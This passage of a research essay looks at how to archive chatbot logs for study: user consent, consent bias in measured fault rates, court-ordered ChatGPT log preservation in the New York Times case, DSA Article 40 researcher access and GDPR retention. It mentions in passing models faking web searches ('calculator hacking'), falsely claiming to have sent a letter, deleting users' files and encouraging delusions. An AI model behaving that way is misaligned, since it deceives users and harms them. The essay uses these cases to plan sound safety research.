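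The same limits would protect the son, whose illness is the subject of the letter. Consent is harder when the user is a child. A parent can usually give permission on a child's behalf, but would have to read the chat to make an informed decision. That could betray a child who had asked about their sexuality or about violence at home. An archive should probably not accept children's logs through the ordinary form. A company could still count known faults in them, and might ask the users again once they are adults if the chats still exist. Excluding these logs would leave the archive with little evidence about how models treat children, which is a serious gap.

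Some users in crisis may agree too readily. Someone in a delusional spiral may believe that they and the chatbot have made a historic discovery, and choose public release so that the world can see it. The archive could hold such a log in the enclave and wait, say, six months before asking again and offering quotation or release. It should not send any request while a person appears to be in immediate danger. Many people in the delusional-spirals study came forward after recognising that they had been harmed. That is a better time to ask, but waiting for it would miss anyone who never recognises the harm.

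Under the Belfast agreements, interviewees' control over their interviews ended when they died, so the college handed over Hughes's interviews after his death. The interviewees had at least accepted this condition, unlike a chatbot user who never expected to donate anything.

The form should therefore ask living donors what should happen to their logs after they die. If a user left no instructions, relatives could request a study of the log, as some families did in the delusional-spirals research. But the user may have been complaining about those relatives, so an independent reviewer should look for signs of what the user would have wanted. The archive should normally allow no more than enclave reading.

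### How refusals change the measured rate

Even a well-designed form will produce a biased sample, because people will not all consent equally often. Let *r* be the true rate of a behaviour, *a* the share of affected conversations whose users consent, and *b* the same share for all other conversations. The rate in the archive is

*ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*],

which for a rare behaviour is very close to *r* × *a*/*b*.

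Suppose a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the archive requests 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them contain the fault. If only 10% of users whose conversations contain the fault consent, compared with 20% of other users, the archive receives 100 conversations with the fault and about 2 million without it. The measured rate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. Researchers would also need about 60,000 donated conversations, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing one case.

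This bias adds to the effect of deletion. In the earlier example, deletion alone reduced the measured rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 22,500. If affected users also consented half as often as other users, the measured rate would fall to 1 in 45,000.

The bias can also be upward. People whose files a model has deleted may be eager to share the evidence, and if they consented twice as often as others, the measured rate of deletions would be about double the true one. Researchers who don't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether the archive's figure is too high or too low.

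A company could measure the bias for a known fault by running the same classifier on all its logs and on the donated ones, but it would then already have the overall rate, and the archive's estimate would add little. Nobody could calculate the correction for an unknown fault. Comparisons between models are safer, because the bias cancels out if affected users of both models are equally reluctant to donate. That assumption could fail if, for example, newspapers had covered only one model's fault.

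### Whether individual consent can scale

This process may be too slow for the problem it is meant to solve. If 5% of users agreed, collecting the 300,000 conversations needed to look for a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 would take 6 million requests, or 12 million if users affected by the behaviour agreed half as often. People who received such requests regularly would probably soon stop reading them, and their consent would then be no more considered than a one-time click.

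Relying on individual consent is also a poor way to find unknown anomalies. Users won't know to volunteer a conversation that contains a fault they didn't notice, such as calculator hacking. By the time researchers recognise the fault, the company may have deleted the relevant logs, and it would then be too late to ask users to share them.

The objection holds for discovery, but is much weaker for cases that someone has already found. Suppose a company's safety staff, who can read flagged chats under its existing policies, confirm 90 examples of a new fault. The company could ask all 90 users to give their conversations to the archive. If 30% agreed, researchers would have 27 transcripts. If each user had a 30% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree is about 97% with only ten known cases, and about 66% with three.

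Consent bias matters less when the aim is to show that a fault occurred, because one genuine transcript is enough to do that and gives researchers a prompt to rerun. They would still need an aggregate query to learn how common the fault is across all users. Donated transcripts could also understate the harm, since the people worst affected may be the least willing to share.

The company should not decide alone which users to ask, because it could leave out the most embarrassing cases. An outside body could check that every confirmed case led to a request, unless there was a documented reason not to ask, such as immediate danger. An email or phone notification about the request should not describe the conversation, because a partner or employer might see it.

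Some users will be upset to learn that staff have read their chat, and many will not answer. The archive should treat silence as refusal and not keep the transcript. It could still publish a constructed prompt that reproduces the fault, provided nothing in it comes from the user's life.

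## Access compelled by courts and by European law

A court can order a company to hand over a user's conversation without asking the user, even if the user has refused to give it to an archive. European law also lets some researchers request data from very large online services, and this will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had built their models with millions of its articles. Other publishers and groups of authors brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it repeated their articles, and in January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

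In *Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang directed OpenAI on 13 May to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already set aside.

The order should have given OpenAI several months of logs without the bias that deletion causes, but whether it did is disputed. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply and kept deleting logs. This is one side's account, but the judge also said in February that there was still "an ongoing issue" about compliance. The publishers add that OpenAI destroyed almost all its API logs and says it does not control those of its enterprise customers. The preservation dispute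 has therefore done little to fill the gap in data on business use.

OpenAI told the publishers what share of all ChatGPT conversations it had deleted by March 2025. Researchers would need this figure to correct for deletion, but it is redacted in the public copy of the motion.

### How the parties arrived at 20 million logs

In its objection to the later production order, OpenAI (2025) explains that it compresses older logs and moves them to offline storage, where only a little metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. Storing a research archive this way would save money, but it would make searching the logs for a newly discovered fault slow and expensive.

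The parties therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to decompress and de-identify them.

In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats related to the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI says it also offered general data on how people in the sample had used ChatGPT, which would have been much like the results of an aggregate query.

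The search proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that when one party controls the search tool, the other cannot check what it missed. Researchers who rely on a company's classifier have the same problem.

Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the whole sample. Chats that did not repeat the publishers' work could still matter, because OpenAI might use them to argue that its copying was fair use. Another court had dealt with a sample of 5 million records in a case against Anthropic, but OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to produce that sample voluntarily. In a second objection, OpenAI challenged an order to give the same 20 million conversations to the authors' side.

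### The privacy safeguards

According to the National Law Review, Wang considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, by de-identification, and by a protective order restricting how the parties could use the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026, finding no authority that required the court to choose the least burdensome option.

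OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. That reasoning may settle whether a court can order OpenAI to hand over the conversations, but it does not mean users agreed to let strangers read them.

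Sampling protects users mainly by leaving most conversations out. If OpenAI held 50 billion logs, a random sample of 20 million would give each log a 1 in 2,500 chance of inclusion. The protection is weaker for frequent users. Someone with 461 conversations, the average among InVivoGPT's donors, would have about a 17% chance of having at least one in the sample.

De-identification often leaves people identifiable, so their privacy depends heavily on the protective order. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers' teams can search the logs but may not copy or print irrelevant material. This rule relies on people obeying it, although lawyers who break a court order have more to lose than most researchers who break a website's terms.

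### What OpenAI produced

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, an average of nearly a thousand per conversation. It had used an AI redaction tool and added extra layers of its own. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable". A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, though the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses.

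The sample had also changed since the publishers chose it. They allege that OpenAI replaced over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion puts the total at 10% of the sample, although these two figures add up to about 9%. The publishers' expert concluded that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved material from the web. If the expert is right, the sample would also give a misleading picture of any fault that occurs mainly during web searches.

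The publishers then learned of two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. They say OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 and had already removed identifying details from it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against repeating protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference.

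OpenAI had argued that these collections were incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026 it said the larger one had been available for inspection for over a year. The publishers question how OpenAI could have fought so hard against producing a collection it had already made available. In a Reuters report, Brittain quotes the Times's lead lawyer accusing OpenAI of calling such searches infeasible while concealing that it had already run them.

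*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) also describes the July motion, in which the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs in its defence. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying of their work. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on the main copyright dispute.

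### Why lawyers' access is not a research archive

A random sample of 20 million conversations should contain about 200 cases of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000. The sample would therefore be far more useful than WildChat for studying rare faults in ChatGPT, but researchers outside the case cannot use it. Protective orders normally limit confidential material to the lawsuit and require the parties to return or destroy it afterwards. If a publisher's expert noticed ChatGPT encouraging a delusion, they could not simply publish the chat or pass it to a psychologist.

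The lawsuit also determined which records the parties collected. The publishers originally asked for conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before GPT-5 existed. Because they were looking for copied articles, they had no reason to preserve the tools, settings or hidden reasoning that a study of another fault might need.

Still, the litigation has revealed facts that a voluntary research project might have missed, because OpenAI's employees had to answer questions under oath. For example, OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. Without such documentation, researchers who open the logs in ten years might misread them.

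Like the Belfast subpoenas, the case shows that an archive cannot promise that only researchers will ever see its records. OpenAI had created its 78 million de-identified logs for its own purposes, but once they existed, the publishers could request them specifically.

### How ChatGPT came under the Digital Services Act

The European route is designed for research. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to vetted researchers. A regulator approves these researchers for a particular project.

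On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The law firm Slaughter and May describes it as the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027 and include risk assessments and independent audits.

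Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can obtain data that is already public on the service if they meet certain conditions. For ChatGPT, this might include conversations that users have shared by link, although that is an interpretation. Private logs would fall under Article 40(4), which has stricter conditions.

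### From application to access

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out most of the procedure under Article 40(4), while the DSA itself sets the deadlines for a company's first objection.

1. **Researchers apply through an online portal.** They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
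2. **They justify the request.** The application describes the data and the planned research, explains why access is necessary and proportionate, and says how the team will limit privacy and security risks. If the data are personal, it must also state a legal basis for using them.
3. **A national regulator decides.** Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to their own, but the coordinator in the country where the company is established makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. For OpenAI, this should be Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
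4. **The coordinator sets the terms.** It sends the company a "reasoned request" with the dates on which access begins and ends, and publishes a summary. It may let researchers receive the data or require them to work in a secure enclave.
5. **The company can object.** It has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have access to the data or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
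6. **The company can ask for mediation.** It must do so within five working days and pay the costs. The coordinator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

The coordinator decides case by case whether data require an enclave, considering how sensitive the data are and what protection the researchers have offered. If the coordinator requires one, its operator must give each researcher a separate account, record their access and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply metadata and documentation, such as codebooks and lists of changes to the service. It may not restrict which analytical software the researchers use unless the coordinator's request specifies the restriction.

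Commercial concerns do not automatically justify refusing access, though they may lead to tighter conditions. Researchers are therefore in a stronger position than the groups in Anthropic's pilot, which could study only what the company agreed to run.

The process is slow, however. A team that applied on 4 January 2027 might wait until 26 April for a decision, even without public holidays. If OpenAI objected and mediation took the full time allowed, the dispute could last until late August. GPT-5.1 will have left OpenAI's standard API before the first decision, so the team could not use that API to rerun prompts from its logs. Article 40 gives access to data, but researchers probably could not use it to make a company run a retired model.

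### Early experience with other platforms

Researchers could begin applying for private data on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's regulation took effect. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, expected the first decisions in late February 2026. After taking part in a pilot with regulators and a meeting with major platforms, they predicted delays, technical obstacles and legal resistance. Some platforms preferred to have researchers propose hypotheses, which the platforms would test themselves.

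Pierri and colleagues illustrate why this may be unsafe with a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. The published research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because it left out temporary changes Meta had made to its algorithms around the 2020 US election. The duty to provide lists of changes could help prevent a similar mistake with ChatGPT, whose behaviour may change when OpenAI edits a system prompt.

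The same researchers say that teams often need data to win a grant, but without a grant they cannot fund the time and legal help needed to apply for data. Large universities may therefore benefit most from a right that is formally open to many research organisations.

Even access to public data has caused disputes. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) report that the Commission opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over researchers' access. AliExpress made binding commitments, and the Commission reached preliminary findings against the other three. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Requests for private conversations are likely to meet more resistance.

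There is some evidence that the procedure can work for AI products. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, reduce visits to news sites. But that study concerns clicks and media diversity, so it does not show that a researcher could read someone's chatbot messages.

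### Whether researchers could obtain conversation logs

A request for ChatGPT logs would raise several questions that the law does not clearly answer.

| Question | What is clear | What is interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the designation cover ordinary chat? | The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and calls it a "hybrid service" | Whether researchers can request chats in which ChatGPT did not search the web |
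| Can a rare model fault be a systemic risk? | The risks listed in the DSA include harm to public health, minors and mental well-being | How rare or minor a fault can be and still qualify |
| Are personal messages necessary and proportionate? | The coordinator must assess both and can require an enclave | Whether any request for full chats would pass |
| Can researchers obtain old logs? | A company can object that it does not have the data | Whether logs in compressed storage count as unavailable |

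ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate these answers from those that use search. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. This could count against access to ordinary chats. But the DSA requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. Their argument is plausible, since the same model writes both kinds of answer, but a regulator or court could reject it.

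The DSA sets no minimum rate for a systemic risk. If each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users had one conversation a day, a fault that occurred in 1 in 100,000 conversations would appear about 1,600 times daily. The case for access would be strong if the fault encouraged self-harm, but weaker if it produced clumsy spreadsheet formulas. The law also allows research that aims to detect systemic risks, so researchers should not have to prove in advance that one exists. They would still need to connect their research to one of the listed harms.

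Some of the examples from earlier sections would probably support a request better than others. Calculator hacking is clearly connected to search, because it imitates a web search. Researchers might describe it as a consumer protection problem, though calling it systemic could be an exaggeration. Delusional spirals are clearly connected to mental well-being but often involve no web search. The chatbot's false claim to have written to Mrs Calder would be a poor basis for a request on either ground, unless researchers had evidence that such claims were causing wider harm.

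The requirement that access be necessary and proportionate may be the hardest to meet. The regulation's examples of data that researchers might request include users' comments, profiles and histories of what they have seen, but not private chatbot conversations. These are only examples, and the Commission says the list may grow. Researchers must also explain why other sources would not be enough. OpenAI's comparison with WildChat would help them do this, since it showed how inaccurate predictions from public chats can be, especially for agents.

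A staged request would be more likely to succeed than a demand for 20 million full transcripts. Researchers could first ask for counts, then check a random sample in an enclave, and only then open a limited number of flagged chats. Counts would reveal little about an unknown fault, so researchers looking for one would have to justify reading a sample from the start.

Researchers would not necessarily need users' consent. Under the regulation, a reasoned request creates a legal obligation that lets the company share personal data, including sensitive data such as health information. The researchers need their own legal basis, which can be a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. Users may not expect this, which is a good reason to limit how much of their conversations anyone reads.

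Even a successful request would not create an archive, because access ends on a set date and Article 40 does not require companies to keep logs for future requests. A coordinator could not recover a chat that a user had deleted and OpenAI had erased. The right of access also covers only designated services, so researchers could not use it to compare ChatGPT with Claude unless the Commission designated Claude too.

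### How long European law lets an archive keep logs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. Article 5 allows longer storage for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest. It also treats these uses as compatible with the original purpose of collection, so a company may be able to keep logs for research even though it collected them to provide a chatbot.

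Article 89 requires an archive to collect no more data than it needs, protect that data, and use records that do not identify people whenever these would serve the research equally well. Sensitive information, such as details of health, religion or politics, needs a further legal basis, which may be explicit consent or a specific EU or national law. A broad collection of chats would almost certainly include such information.

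The GDPR's archiving provision may be narrower than its name suggests. The regulation's introductory text describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to acquire, preserve and provide access to records of lasting value. A national archive could fit this description, but an AI company storing its own logs probably would not. A university would more likely rely on the research provision, which regulators should interpret broadly under the GDPR.

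Neither provision sets a maximum number of years, so an archive could keep logs for decades if it could explain what research still required them. The possibility that someone may find a use for them is unlikely to be enough. A plan to keep 300,000 random conversations for each model, to look for rare behaviour, would be easier to defend than keeping everything.

### When data count as anonymous

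The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so an archive could keep such data forever. To decide whether data are anonymous, regulators consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. In the re-identification experiments, a model could match an interview to a published paper for less than 50 cents, so an archive can hardly argue that such an attempt is too expensive to be likely.

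In 2014 European regulators suggested asking whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. Long chat histories could easily allow all three. In September 2025 the EU's highest court said that the same coded records may be personal data for an organisation that can identify people, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to do so. This might help researchers in an enclave without internet access, though less so if a chat contained enough detail for a reader to recognise the user.

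The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued a draft test in 2026 for whether data is anonymous. An archive should not base its plans on the draft, because the Board may change it. A court could also reject the final guidelines, since they would be the regulators' interpretation of the law.

The table applies the GDPR's existing test to the kinds of record an archive might hold. All the answers are interpretations.

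| Record | Likely status | What an archive could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from large groups, and constructed prompts with no user details | Usually anonymous | Indefinitely |
| Short, impersonal chats that nobody can link to the user's other chats | Possibly anonymous | For as long as they pass repeated privacy tests |
| Other de-identified chats | Personal data | For as long as a documented research purpose requires |
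| Long histories and chats about sensitive subjects | Personal data, often with extra protection | A limited number, with a specific legal basis |
| Every log, in case it proves useful | Mostly personal data | Probably not beyond the company's ordinary retention period |

Users can normally ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The GDPR makes an exception for research if erasure would make it impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one ordinary chat from a random sample of 300,000 would do neither, so the archive should delete it. If the chat were the only transcript of a rare and dangerous fault, the archive would have a much stronger legal argument for refusing. But an archive that had promised users they could withdraw should still delete the chat and keep only a description or a constructed prompt that does not identify the user.
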